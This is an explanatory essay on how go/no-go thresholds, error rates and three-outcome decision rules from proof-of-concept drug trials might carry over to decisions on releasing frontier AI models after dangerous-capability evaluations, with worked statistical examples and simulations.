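# Go/no-go thresholds from proof-of-concept drug trials as a model for releasing frontier AI models

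## Proof of concept, deployment and the two kinds of wrong decision

A proof-of-concept trial is a small clinical trial in patients, usually the first that can show whether a new compound has any effect on the disease. A drug company uses the result to decide whether to pay for larger trials (a "go") or abandon the compound (a "no-go"). Developers of the most capable AI models face a similar decision when they test a new model for dangerous abilities and then release it, with or without restrictions, or hold it back. Statisticians have worked for decades on how strong the evidence from a drug trial has to be, how often a company can tolerate wrongly continuing or wrongly stopping, and how many patients the trial needs. Testing AI models before release is a much newer practice, so borrowing from this work is appealing. Can a procedure for deciding whether a drug deserves a larger trial also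 be used to decide whether an AI model may be released?

### Proof of concept among the drug trials

Companies test a new drug in the laboratory and in animals before they test it in people. The human trials then run in phases, and *Step 3*, a public guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives their usual size and length. Phase 1 tests how much of the drug the body tolerates, in 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, over several months. Phase 2 gives the drug to up to several hundred people with the disease, for several months to two years. Phase 3 tests whether the drug benefits patients, and enrols 300 to 3,000 of them for one to four years. Phase 4 follows several thousand more after approval. About 70% of drugs move from phase 1 to phase 2, about 33% of those move on to phase 3, and 25 to 30% of those move on from phase 3. That means six or seven of every hundred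 drugs that enter phase 1 get past phase 3.

*Risks in Finding Doses for a New Drug* (Ting, 2026) places proof of concept at the first phase 2 trial, because healthy volunteers cannot show whether a drug treats a disease they do not have. Researchers typically assign patients at random to a placebo or to the highest dose of the drug that people tolerated in phase 1. If even that dose does no better than the placebo, the company can drop the compound with little hesitation. If it does better, the next trial looks for lower doses that still work. The Assay Guidance Manual's *Early Drug Discovery and Development Guidelines*, a handbook chapter for academic researchers and start-up companies, puts clinical proof of concept at phase 2a, the early part of phase 2. A go decision means the project meets its key criteria and continues to the next decision point, and a no-go means it fails them and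 ends.

Gould observes in *Proof of Concept Trials* that the term "proof of concept" appears often in the literature, generally without a precise definition. According to BioCurate's *Proof of Concept* (2021), a fact sheet for researchers who want to work with drug companies, academics often use the term for a result in cells or animals, and approach companies believing they have already reached a stage that the companies place much later.

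A position paper by Cartwright and colleagues offers something firmer, and it is the likely origin of the phrase "reasonably likely" in this setting. It appeared in 2010 in *Clinical Pharmacology and Therapeutics*, on behalf of PhRMA, the trade association of the large American drug companies. As BioCurate quotes it, proof of concept is the earliest point in development at which the weight of evidence makes it "reasonably likely" that a compound has the "key attributes for success" and that the "key causes of failure are absent". (The FDA uses the same two words for a separate purpose, reported in Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*: judging whether a drug's effect on a substitute measure predicts a real clinical benefit.)

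This is a modest standard, and its first half is easier to meet than its second. A small trial can detect a sizeable benefit, but it is poorly suited to showing that something is absent. *Designing and conducting proof-of-concept chronic pain analgesic clinical trials* (Campbell, Gilron and colleagues, 2019) concedes that small studies are less likely to catch rare but serious side effects. A go decision at this point therefore allows the company only to test the drug in more patients, not to sell it. The FDA describes phase 2 trials as too small to show whether a drug will be beneficial, and *Derisking Phase II Clinical Trials in Heart Failure*, a position paper on heart drugs, accepts that they cannot fully predict the results of phase 3.

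### What it means to release a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. Deployment means making it available for use, which can happen in several ways that differ considerably in risk. A developer may deploy a model to its own staff, who use it to write code or run experiments, long before outsiders know about it. It may give access to selected users, such as outside testers or vetted organisations. It may open the model to the public through an app or a programming interface but keep it on its own computers, where it can monitor how people use the model, tighten the rules or switch it off. Or it may publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. Anyone can then run and alter a copy, and the developer cannot recall it.

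So "go" can mean different kinds of release. Admitting a few vetted users is arguably closest to sending a drug into a larger trial, since exposure stays limited and developers can gather more evidence. Public release looks more like putting the drug on sale.

Before release, developers and outside testers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could lead to severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. These evaluations include expert questions, practical tasks in a sealed-off computer environment, and uplift trials. Uplift trials, the closest of the three to clinical research, compare how well people do a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, with and without the model. Developers then compare the results with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which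 their own policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt.

Safeguards are measures that reduce harm from a capable model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers), monitor use and limit access. A model with a dangerous ability may still be acceptable to deploy if its safeguards work. A release decision therefore needs evidence about both what the model can do and whether its safeguards work.

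To measure what a model can do, evaluators try to draw out its best performance, often by testing a version without the trained refusals. This resembles the drug trial at the highest tolerable dose, except that a drug's failure at that dose gives the company a reason to stop, while a model's failure at a dangerous task under the most favourable conditions gives the developer a reason to proceed.

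### Two errors and one small example

A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, a claim that is rejected only if the data against it are strong enough. In a proof-of-concept trial, the null hypothesis is usually that the drug does no better than the placebo. A type I error, or false positive, is rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and a type II error, or false negative, is failing to reject it when it is false. As Ting describes it, a sponsor that makes a type I error goes on developing a placebo, while one that makes a type II error gives up what may be a very good drug.

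Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when the effect exists, or one minus the type II error rate. A trial with 90% power to detect a large effect may have very little power to detect a small one. *Clinical Trial Simulation* gives the usual values as 5% for the type I error rate and 80% or 90% for power. According to *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*, the 5% is justified only by tradition, and the rate should be chosen based on the consequences of the error. In phase 2, the type I error rate can be 10% or more, because a positive result leads to another trial and does not yet change how doctors treat patients.

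For the simplest case, in which researchers compare the average of one group with a fixed value, power follows from a short formula:

Power = 1 − Φ( z₁₋α − (μ₁ − μ₀) / (σ/√n) )

Here α is the type I error rate and z₁₋α the cut-off it implies, μ₁ − μ₀ is the true effect, σ is the spread between individuals, n is the number of people, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α at 5% and a true effect half as large as the spread, 11 people give a power of about 50% and 25 people give about 80%. At a fixed n, a stricter α raises the cut-off and lowers the power. To reduce both errors at once, researchers have to recruit more people, measure with less noise, or find a setting in which the effect is larger.

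*The Burden of the “False‐Negatives” in Clinical Development* (Burt, Button and colleagues, 2017) simulates what this means for a company's stock of drugs. In the simulation, 100 compounds enter phase 2, and 25 of them work. The type I error rate is 5%, so three or four of the 75 useless compounds pass. Power is 50%, which is assumed to be typical of phase 2, so 12 or 13 of the 25 good drugs fail. If the company raises power to 80% by running larger trials, it loses only five good drugs, and the same number of useless ones pass.

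Burt and colleagues credit the PhRMA paper, by Cartwright and colleagues, with the earlier suggestion that high power in phase 2, which reduces the chance of missing a drug that works, is likely to be justified when the expected return on the drug is large. Campbell and colleagues likewise say a key objective of proof-of-concept trials is to keep the risk of a false negative low while also watching the risk of a false positive.

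### False go and false stop

That advice means something different when applied unchanged to AI, because the same statistical error leads to the opposite wrong decision. Researchers run a proof-of-concept trial to find a benefit, and if they miss it, the company stops. The drug literature has come to use "false negative" for this decision. *Do strict decision criteria hamper productivity in the pharmaceutical industry?* (2021), for example, uses "false negative decisions" for the termination of good drug candidates after phase 2. Evaluators run a dangerous-capability test to find a source of harm. The natural null hypothesis is that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and if evaluators miss the ability, the developer proceeds.

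Naming each mistake by the decision is clearer. A false go is a decision to proceed when the truth, if known, would have called for stopping, and a false stop is a decision to stop or withhold when it would have called for proceeding. The table assumes that the developer holds the model back after a positive result in the danger test and releases it after a negative one.

| Truth | Test result | Drug trial, testing for benefit: decision and consequence | Danger test, testing for harmful ability: decision and consequence |
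|---|---|---|---|
| The effect exists | Positive (correct) | Go: a useful drug enters a larger trial | Stop: a dangerous model stays back until safeguards are adequate |
| The effect exists | Negative (false negative) | **False stop**: patients and the company lose a useful drug | **False go**: a dangerous model reaches users |
| No effect | Positive (false positive) | **False go**: a useless drug enters a larger trial | **False stop**: users lose, or wait for, a model that was safe to release |
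| No effect | Negative (correct) | Stop: the company drops a useless drug | Go: a safe model reaches users |

The simulated drugs can stand in for AI models. Suppose, for illustration, that developers test 100 models, 25 of which have a dangerous ability, and release every model in which the test doesn't detect it, with no further safeguards. At 50% power and a 5% type I error rate, they release 12 or 13 dangerous models and hold back three or four harmless ones. About 84 models pass, and roughly 15% of those are dangerous. Even at 80% power, which is respectable in a clinical trial, they would release five of the 25 dangerous models.

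The consequences of a wrong decision also differ between drugs and models. A false go in phase 2 is usually followed by another trial, and the FDA's *22 Case Studies* (2017) collects instances in which phase 3 did not confirm promising phase 2 results. Those trials cost money and exposed patients to drugs that disappointed, but they revealed the error. A false stop is seldom discovered because, as Burt and colleagues point out, companies do not go on testing the drugs they have dropped. With a model, the situation is nearly the reverse. After a false stop, the developer still has the model and can test it again, though the release is delayed and any good the model would have done in the meantime is lost. After a false go that releases the model to the general public, the people who find the error may be the ones it harms, and if the developer has published the weights, finding the error does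 not undo the release.

In some phase 2 drug trials, though, a false negative is a false go. Researchers in these trials presume that a treatment is worth pursuing and look for evidence that it is futile. *Interpreting a Bayesian phase II futility clinical trial* describes a trial with a 9.2% chance of declaring a worthwhile treatment futile, which is a type I error and a false stop. The trial's power is 80.5%, so a futile treatment has a 19.5% chance of escaping detection and going forward. That false negative is a false go, as it is in a test for danger. The names of the errors depend on the null hypothesis. An AI developer could likewise presume that a model is dangerous and require evidence strong enough to reject that presumption. The type I error rate, which researchers customarily hold to 5%, would then be the rate of false goes.

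## Setting a go/no-go threshold for a proof-of-concept trial

A drug project team decides what to measure, which sizes of effect matter and how often it can accept a wrong decision. Those choices and the number of patients determine the go/no-go threshold, which is how good the result has to be for development to continue. Before anyone sees the data, the team writes the rule down and works out how often it would lead to each decision. *Decision Making in Early Clinical Development* (Frewer, 2018) describes how AstraZeneca has worked this way since 2013. Its teams propose decision criteria for every early trial, and a governance committee approves them when it approves the investment. An AI developer could take the same steps with harm in place of benefit, but many of the difficulties it would face already arise in drug trials.

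### What to measure and how large an effect to ask for

The decision depends on an endpoint, the outcome the trial measures. The outcome that matters most to patients often takes too long to observe in a small early trial. Tuberculosis patients, for example, may relapse months after treatment ends, so researchers looking for shorter treatments want an endpoint they can measure sooner. One candidate is how long bacteria from a patient's sputum take to grow in culture.

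Dufault, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *A flexible multi-metric Bayesian framework for decision-making*, simulated trials that rely on a fast signal. A treatment that was poor on both the fast signal and the final outcome never received a go. With 30 patients per group, a treatment that looked excellent on the fast signal but had a poor final outcome received a go 69.6% of the time. Dufault and colleagues consider such a complete mismatch exceptionally unlikely, but stricter error rates offer little protection against it because they apply to the endpoint the trial measures, not the one the company cares about.

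The team next sets two effect sizes. The lower reference value is the smallest effect worth pursuing, and the target value is the effect the developer hopes for. Both refer to the drug's true effect, which nobody observes. Teams usually take these values from the target product profile, the company's written description of what the drug has to achieve to be useful and to sell. According to *Awareness and use of quantitative decision-making methods in pharmaceutical development* (Thömmes, Sailer and colleagues, 2022), the lower reference value might be the effect of a competitor's drug known to work only mildly.

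In Frewer's main example, cancer patients on standard care go a median of 10 months before their disease worsens or they die. The company wants at least 12 months and hopes for 14.6. Statisticians express these values as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio is the rate at which patients on the new drug get worse or die, divided by the rate in the comparison group, so a ratio below 1 favours the drug. The lower reference value of 12 months corresponds to a hazard ratio of 0.83, and the target of 14.6 months to 0.68.

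A conventional significance test uses neither value. It shows only whether the drug does better than the comparison, and a drug can do better by too little to matter. Fisch, Jones and colleagues (2015) therefore argue in *Bayesian Design of Proof-of-Concept Trials* that significance alone is the wrong criterion for a proof-of-concept decision.

### From two error rates to three outcomes

In 2007, Lalonde and colleagues proposed a rule based on the lower reference value and the target, and Frewer and colleagues adapted it in 2016. The team sets a false-go risk, which is the probability of a go when the true effect is only at the lower reference value, and a false-stop risk, which is the probability of a stop when the true effect is at the target. Frewer and colleagues give 20% as the typical false-go risk and 10% as the typical false-stop risk. The higher tolerance for false gos is consistent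 with *Do strict decision criteria hamper productivity in the pharmaceutical industry?*, which finds that fairly liberal criteria often maximise the value of a drug project.

Companies may adjust these rates from project to project. In *Implementation and practical aspects of quantitative decision-making in clinical drug development* (2022), Abellan, Bonnet and colleagues suggest accepting more false goes when patients badly need a new treatment, and fewer when strong competitors exist or when a go would commit the company to a very expensive trial.

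When the results arrive, the team calculates the estimated effect and its standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves the estimate from the truth. It then draws two bounds around the estimate. With the typical risks, the lower bound is 0.84 standard errors below the estimate and the upper bound is 1.28 standard errors above it. The rule, for an effect where larger is better, is:

- Go if the lower bound is above the lower reference value and the upper bound is above the target.
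- Stop if the upper bound is at or below the target.
- Consider if the upper bound is above the target but the lower bound is not above the lower reference value.

Take a lower reference value of 0, a target of 10 and a standard error of 6. The lower bound is above 0 when the estimate is above 0.84 × 6, or about 5.05. The upper bound is above 10 when the estimate is above 10 − 1.28 × 6, or about 2.3. So the trial gives a go above 5.05, a stop at 2.3 or below, and a consider in between. If estimates follow a normal distribution around the truth, the rule leads to each decision with these probabilities:

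| True effect | Go | Consider | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lower reference value) | 20.0% | 15.0% | 65.0% |
| 5 | 49.7% | 17.6% | 32.7% |
| 10 (target) | 79.5% | 10.5% | 10.0% |

An estimate of 5.05, barely half the target, is enough for a go because a drug whose true effect is 10 will produce an estimate below 5.05 about one time in five by chance. A go therefore requires good evidence that the drug exceeds the lower reference value, but it requires only that the target remain plausible.

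A more precise trial can satisfy the lower condition and fail the upper one. Suppose the standard error is 3 and the estimate is 5. The bounds are then about 2.5 and 8.8, so the drug very probably has some effect but probably falls short of the target. Under the published rule, the decision is "stop". Abellan and colleagues note that a team could reasonably choose otherwise, for instance "go" if it cares more about the lower reference value. They advise against calling this result "consider", because that word would then cover both trials too imprecise to decide anything and trials that found a middling drug.

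### How many patients, and how often the rule is wrong

With two groups of n patients each and a standard deviation of σ between individuals, the standard error is σ√(2/n). If σ is 30, a standard error of 6 requires 50 patients per group. The go and stop limits meet, eliminating the consider zone, at a standard error of about 4.7, which requires 82 patients per group. By accepting a consider zone, the company in this example needs almost 40% fewer patients.

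Thömmes and colleagues point out that a consider zone makes a go less likely for a good drug and a stop less likely for a poor one. They add that looking at further data afterwards still leaves an increased risk of a wrong decision. AstraZeneca therefore limits how often a trial may end in the zone. In Frewer's scheme, the probability of ending there is low if it is below 10% and unacceptable if it is 30% or more. The limit applies at both the lower reference value and the target.

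The table of probabilities for each possible truth, which statisticians call the operating characteristics, is what the governance committee needs to see. Frewer gives this one for the cancer trial:

| True hazard ratio | Go | Consider | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 (target) | 67.3% | 22.7% | 10.0% |
| 0.83 (lower reference value) | 20.0% | 29.7% | 50.3% |
| 0.90 | 9.3% | 21.9% | 68.8% |
| 1.00 (no effect) | 2.1% | 9.3% | 88.6% |

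For a trial of this size, the limits work out at observed hazard ratios of about 0.73 for a go and 0.83 for a stop. Thömmes and colleagues, who retell the example from the 2016 paper, give 0.72 and 0.86. That is a wider gap, of the kind a trial with fewer events would have. (In a trial of this sort, precision depends on the number of events, meaning patients who get worse or die, and not directly on the number enrolled.)

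Frewer also sizes the trial by the conventional method, with a 20% type I error rate and 90% power to detect a hazard ratio of 0.685, which takes 126 events. These error rates look the same as those in the decision rule, but the trial now has a 37.2% chance of ending in the consider zone if the drug's true effect equals the lower reference value. The conventional calculation compares the target with no effect, whereas the decision rule has to distinguish 0.68 from 0.83, which is much harder. By the same formula, separating those two values with no consider zone would take about 450 events.

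Teams can avoid this mismatch by first choosing how likely a go should be when the drug meets the target, then using the rule to calculate the sample size. This is harder when each patient either responds or does not, because the number of responders needed for a go must be a whole number, so adding a patient can lower the chance of a go. In one of Frewer's examples, the lower reference value is a 10% response rate and the target is 25%. With 15 patients, a go takes three responders, and a drug at the target has a 76% chance of a go. With 16 patients, a go takes four responders, and the chance drops to 59.5%. AstraZeneca's look-up tables avoid this problem by giving the smallest sample size that is acceptable along with every larger one. In this example, that size is 20 patients if the company tolerates a consider zone of about 30%, and 35 if it wants no zone.

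A team can also look at the data partway through. In the cancer trial, Frewer's team considered stopping after 87 events if the observed hazard ratio was 0.90 or worse. This would end the trial early for 68.6% of drugs with no effect, but it would raise the chance of stopping a drug that meets the target, either early or at the end, from 10.0% to 15.2%. *BOP2-DC* (2021), another phase 2 design, normally allows only "stop" or "continue" at these early looks, since researchers usually want more data even when the first results are promising.

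### Requiring a minimum estimated effect

Under the three-outcome rule, a drug can get a go decision even when the data give it only about a 20% chance of reaching the target. Wei, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Toolbox to Facilitate Quantitative Decision Science in Drug Development*, find it more intuitive to specify the effect a drug must show in the trial.

Roychoudhury, Scheuer and Neuenschwander (2019), in *Beyond p-values*, build their dual-criterion design around such a number, which they call the decision value. The decision is a go if the result is statistically significant and the estimated effect is at least as good as the decision value. It is a no-go if the result meets neither condition, and the trial is inconclusive if the result meets only one. A result is significant if its one-sided p-value is no larger than a chosen α, where the p-value is the probability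 of a result at least this favourable if the drug did nothing.

The minimum sample size is the one at which an estimate exactly equal to the decision value is also just significant:

n_min = σ² × z₁₋α² / (NV − DV)²

NV is the null value (usually no effect), DV is the decision value, and z₁₋α is the cut-off corresponding to α. For a trial that compares the time to an event in two groups of equal size, n is the number of events, σ is 2, and NV and DV are logarithms of hazard ratios.

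A trial in non-small-cell lung cancer used the design to compare standard care with standard care plus the new drug. On standard care, the median time before patients got worse or died was about five months. Experts thought the drug needed to add at least two months, which corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 0.70. The trial team set α at 0.1. The formula gives 4 × 1.28² / (ln 0.70)², or 52 events, and the team raised this to 70 to have a better chance of recognising a very good drug. It expected to enrol about 200 patients.

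| True hazard ratio | Go, 52 events | Go, 70 events | Inconclusive, 70 events | No-go, 70 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.887 | 0.920 | 0.027 | 0.053 |
| 0.6 | 0.711 | 0.740 | 0.064 | 0.196 |
| 0.7 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0.417 |
| 0.8 | 0.315 | 0.288 | 0.076 | 0.636 |
| 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.068 | 0.032 | 0.900 |

The last row resolves a discrepancy in the paper. The text gives the type I error rate as 0.032, but in the paper's table that figure is the probability of an inconclusive result for a useless drug, and the probability of a go is 0.068. A direct calculation also gives 0.068. Both figures are below the permitted 0.1 because a go requires an estimate of 0.70 or lower, which is stricter than the 0.736 needed for significance with 70 events.

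In the row for 0.7, where the true effect equals the decision value, the probability of a go is one half at both sample sizes because an estimate is about equally likely to land on either side of the truth. Adding patients brings the estimates closer to the decision value without changing that balance. (In a trial smaller than the minimum, significance becomes the harder condition to meet, and the probability falls below one half.) Roychoudhury and colleagues report that some reviewers took the 50% to mean that the trial was underpowered. The 50% is intentional, since a higher figure would favour a go for a borderline drug. The relevant power is at effects clearly better than the decision value, such as a hazard ratio of 0.5, where it is 0.92.

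Conventional designs also require a minimum estimated effect, but they leave it implicit. The paper compares two such designs, both with 38 events and both designed to detect a true hazard ratio of 0.5. With a 10% type I error rate and 80% power, the trial succeeds if the estimated hazard ratio is 0.659 or lower. With a 20% error rate and 90% power, it succeeds at 0.761 or lower. A clinician who had agreed to either pair of error rates might not realise that the first threshold is stricter than the 0.70 the experts wanted and the second is considerably more lenient.

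### Bayesian rules and the probability of success

The calculations so far assume a true effect and work out how often the data would lead to the wrong decision. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how likely different effects seemed before the trial. It combines this with the data to give a posterior distribution. The team can then base its rule on the probability that the drug is good enough.

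Abellan and colleagues illustrate this with a trial of a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The trial measures the difference between the groups on a cognitive scale, with 2 points as the minimum worthwhile effect and 3 as the target. The decision is stop if the probability that the effect is below 3 exceeds 90%. Otherwise, it is go if the probability that the effect is above 2 exceeds 70%, and consider if it does not. With 80 patients per group, an estimated effect above 2.50 points leads to a go and one below 1.78 to a stop. A drug whose true effect is at the target gets a go 70.2% of the time and a stop 10% of the time, while a drug at the minimum gets a go 30% of the time. Because the prior in this example contains almost no information, the Bayesian rule is equivalent to the three-outcome rule with a false-go risk of 30%.

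An informative prior can change the decision. In the earlier example, the lower reference value was 0, the target was 10 and the standard error was 6. If the estimate is 6 and the prior is uninformative, there is an 84% probability that the effect is above 0 and a 75% probability that it is below 10, so the result is a go. With a sceptical prior centred on 0 and given as much weight as the trial, the first probability falls to 76% and the second rises to 95%, so the same data lead to a stop.

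Regulators therefore want to see how such rules perform. In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), for trials whose main evidence on effectiveness and safety comes from a Bayesian analysis. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), a commentary on the draft, stresses that companies still have to report operating characteristics under a range of scenarios and test how far their conclusions depend on the prior.

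A Bayesian rule does not make up for a lack of patients either. The documentation for the BayesianQDM software package gives an example with 12 patients per group. The rule gives a go if there is at least a 50% probability that the drug raises the response rate by more than 20 percentage points, and a no-go if there is at least an 80% probability that it raises the rate by 10 points or less. If nine patients respond on the drug and four in the comparison group, the first probability is 85%, and the decision is a go. If the response rate is 30% in both groups, a useless drug would get a go 13% of the time. The documentation then tightens the rule to keep the chance of this error below 5%, while limiting the chance of a no-go to 20% for a drug that doubles the response rate to 60%. Under the tighter rule, even that effective drug gets a go only 36% of the time, down from 69%, and 45% of its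 trials end undecided.

A go also commits the company to a further trial, so the team may want to know how likely that trial is to succeed. The predictive probability of success, also known as assurance, estimates this by averaging the trial's power over all the effects that remain plausible, whereas power itself assumes a particular true effect. In the same example, with an estimate of 6 and an uninformative prior, suppose the phase 3 trial has nine times as many patients and hence a standard error of 2. It succeeds if its estimate is above 3.92, the cut-off for a one-sided type I error rate of 2.5%. If the true effect is exactly 6, the trial has a power of 85%. But the true effect could easily be 2 or 10, so the probability of success is only about 63%. A larger phase 3 trial would raise this figure a little, but not above 84%, the probability that the drug has any benefit.

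Abellan and colleagues describe a rule that gives a go when the predictive probability of success is above 70%, a stop when it is below 30%, and a consider in between. They count phase 3 as a success only if the result is clinically relevant as well as significant. Even on the easier definition used here, an estimate of 6 would be a consider under these cut-offs, although it is a go under the three-outcome rule. The predictive version takes the next trial into account, but the team needs at least a rough plan for that trial before phase 2 begins.

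### Where the procedure goes wrong

These error rates hold only if the company follows the rule it wrote down. Suppose the estimate in the running example is 4, which is a "consider". Someone on the team might argue that patients badly need the drug and that a false-go risk of 30% would have been reasonable. That would lower the limit for a go to about 3.15, and the drug would pass. The argument might have been a good one before the trial. But once the team makes it in response to the result, the 20% in the protocol no longer describes how the company decides, and no one can say what the real rate is. Abellan and colleagues want teams to use their scientific judgement when they set the criteria, so that they can apply the rule almost automatically later. They would still allow amendments for outside events, such as a change in the competition.

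How often companies keep to their rules is uncertain. Thömmes and colleagues report a 2019 survey in which about two-thirds of the 101 respondents said that teams followed a trial's pre-set rules as planned, or almost always did. The authors do not regard the respondents as representative, and the answers were not checked against actual decisions.

Another mistake is to take a number from one kind of design and use it in another. Roychoudhury and colleagues describe a conventional trial with 80% power to detect a hazard ratio of 0.667, where an estimate of 0.754 is good enough for success. If a team uses 0.667 as the decision value of a dual-criterion design, the estimate must be at least as good as the effect the team hoped the drug would have. The power at 0.667 then drops from 80% to 50%, and the team will abandon many drugs that the original design would have kept.

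The team needs to plan how it will handle a result in the consider zone, because the company eventually has to continue or stop. Cytel's *Decision Making in Early Clinical Development* (2016), a report on an earlier talk by Frewer, says the team should also develop criteria for this decision, based for example on a secondary endpoint or a competitor's data on a similar drug. In Frewer's scheme, a supporting endpoint determines the decision only when the main endpoint falls in the zone, so a good secondary result cannot reverse a stop. He adds that a company with many promising drugs may drop those in the zone, while a company with few may continue with them.

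Without a plan for "consider" results, the actual error rates can be far from the intended ones. In the running example, a company reluctant to give up might treat every "consider" as a "go". It would then continue with 35% of drugs at the lower reference value, when it had meant to allow 20%. A company short of money might treat every "consider" as a "stop" and lose about 20% of the drugs that meet the target, twice what it intended.

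The position of the inconclusive zone also depends on the design. Roychoudhury and colleagues consider a lung cancer trial in which four of 27 patients respond. This result is inconclusive under a three-outcome design that fixes the error rates in advance, but a no-go under their own rule, because it is neither significant nor large enough. *A time-to-event three-outcome design for randomized phase II cancer trials* (2025) makes the size of the zone an explicit choice, with two settings that the team has to fix before the trial starts. The paper's reason is practical, since an inconclusive final result, unlike an early look at the data, comes when the trial is already over.

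## Why early drug trials guard against stopping a good drug

The three-outcome rule typically allows twice as much risk of a false go as of a false stop, whereas conventional error rates are stricter about false gos. It allows more false gos because the next trial usually exposes them, while a false stop tends to be final. *Optimal, minimax and admissible two-stage design for phase II oncology clinical trials* likewise treats a false stop as the more serious error, since researchers may never return to a drug they have rejected.

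Lee, Whitehead and colleagues (2014), in *The statistical interpretation of pilot trials*, note that a false positive in a pilot trial mainly harms the sponsor, who pays for a larger study that was not worth running. They cite other statisticians who recommend a one-sided type I error rate of 20%, or even 25%, at this stage.

### Deriving the threshold from the two costs

How lenient the company should be depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the drug works, given everything the company knows after the trial. If the company proceeds, it makes a false go with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C(false go). If it stops, its expected loss is p × C(false stop). Proceeding is the better choice when the first loss is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

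p > C(false go) / [C(false go) + C(false stop)]

If a false go means a loss of 100 and a false stop means a loss of 400, the company should proceed when p, the probability that the drug works, is above 100/500, or 0.2. At p = 0.25, proceeding has an expected loss of 75 and stopping has an expected loss of 100, so the company should continue even though the drug will probably fail. If the two losses were equal, the threshold would be 0.5.

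This 0.2 threshold is easy to confuse with the 20% false-go risk. The threshold applies to the probability that the drug works, given the data. The false-go risk is the probability of a go decision if the drug is not good enough. To calculate one from the other, the company also needs to know how often drugs of this kind work.

Mallinckrodt, Molenberghs and colleagues (2012), in *A portfolio-based approach to optimize proof-of-concept clinical trials*, connect the two with an equation that balances the expected losses before the trial:

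α × (1 − p₀) × C(false go) = β × p₀ × C(false stop)

α is the one-sided false-positive rate, β is the false-negative rate, and p₀ is the probability, before any testing in patients, that the drug works. If a third of drugs work and the loss from a false stop is ten times the loss from a false go, α should be five times β, for instance 25% and 5%. If only a fifth work, α should be two and a half times β. (The paper's example pairs an α of 2.5% with a β of 6.25%, which inverts the ratio. β should be 1%.) The equation is a guide to the ratio, since balancing the two losses does not always minimise their sum.

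A company may find it hard to estimate what a drug it never developed would have been worth. *A “Backward” Bayesian Method for Determination of Criteria for Making Go/No-Go Decisions* starts from what would count as success in phase 3 and works back to a range of go/no-go criteria for the early trial. For each one, it plots the expected financial loss and the probability of dropping a valuable compound. The company then chooses the combination it can tolerate, without having to convert both into one sum of money.

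### What the second trial adds

Suppose a company accepts a 20% false-go rate at proof of concept, then runs one confirmatory trial with a one-sided type I error rate of 2.5%, and both trials have 90% power. An ineffective drug passes both with probability 0.20 × 0.025 = 0.005, or one in 200. An effective drug passes both with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81.

If the company could sell a drug straight after proof of concept, the chance of selling it would rise to 0.20 for a useless drug and 0.90 for a useful one. Out of 100 drugs, 25 of which work, the company would sell 22 or 23 useful drugs and 15 useless ones. With the second trial, it sells about 20 useful drugs and most likely no useless ones. An AI developer that went directly from testing to public release would be relying only on the equivalent of the proof-of-concept trial.

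The company could reach the same 0.005 and 0.81 with a single large trial, but every drug would have to go through it. If all the trials are designed to detect the same effect, testing in two steps takes about 30% fewer patients on average, because most of the useless drugs drop out after the small trial. The small trial can have a lenient threshold and still save a good deal of money.

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the errors are independent. A lucky result in the first trial is unlikely to recur in the second, but an error caused by a flaw that both trials share will recur. Suppose a quarter of the false gos come from such a flaw, for example an endpoint that improves without any benefit to patients, and that these drugs always pass the second trial. An ineffective drug then passes both trials with probability 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.025, or about 0.054, more than ten times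 the original figure.

Lee and colleagues give a real example of a second look that measured something different. They analysed the first 40 patients from a completed trial of leg ulcer clinics as if they were a pilot. At three months, results from the 31 patients with full data favoured the clinics over care from district nurses by 12.8 points on a 100-point scale of general health. The p-value was 0.065, low enough for a go at a 10% threshold. At 12 months, the difference in the full trial was 3.3 points, which could easily have been chance. The early result may have been a fluke, or the benefit may have been real and then faded. If it faded, a second three-month trial might well have led to the same error.

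The confirmatory trial must also take place, and the company must accept its result. If the company overlooked one failure in ten, an ineffective drug's chance of getting through would rise from 0.5% to about 2.5%. Even a binding trial may stop fewer poor drugs than its 2.5% false-positive rate suggests, because that rate applies to drugs with no effect. In *Interpreting a Bayesian phase II futility clinical trial*, a futile treatment that escapes detection has a 17.8% chance of a significant result in phase 3, compared with 68.6% for a worthwhile one.

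Finally, a low threshold makes sense only if a false go does limited harm before it is caught. Patients in phase 3 can suffer from a drug that does not help them, but they are a known group under medical supervision, and the trial can be stopped. If a false go could do great damage before the next test, the loss would be far greater than the price of a trial, and the threshold would have to be higher.

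### What the simulations found

Burt and colleagues simulated 100 compounds entering phase 2, 25 of which work, and followed them through phase 3 to estimate costs and returns. A phase 2 study costs $40 million in the base scenario and more when it needs more patients. Phase 3 costs $163 million per drug, and each success returns $2.5 billion. Burt and colleagues set three of the scenarios in advance and found the fourth, with a 20% type I error rate and 95% power, by searching for the most productive combination. The last column of the table is calculated from the error rates by division.

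| Phase 2 type I error rate and power | Useful drugs entering phase 3 | Useless drugs entering phase 3 | Useful drugs that pass both phases | Cost of both phases | Profit | Chance that a drug stopped in phase 2 works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 50% | 12.5 | 3.8 | 10.1 | $6.7bn | $18.6bn | 15% |
| 5%, 80% | 20.0 | 3.8 | 16.2 | $12.0bn | $28.5bn | 7% |
| 1%, 50% | 12.5 | 0.8 | 10.1 | $9.1bn | $16.2bn | 14% |
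| 20%, 95% | 23.8 | 15.0 | 19.2 | $15.1bn | $33.1bn | 2% |

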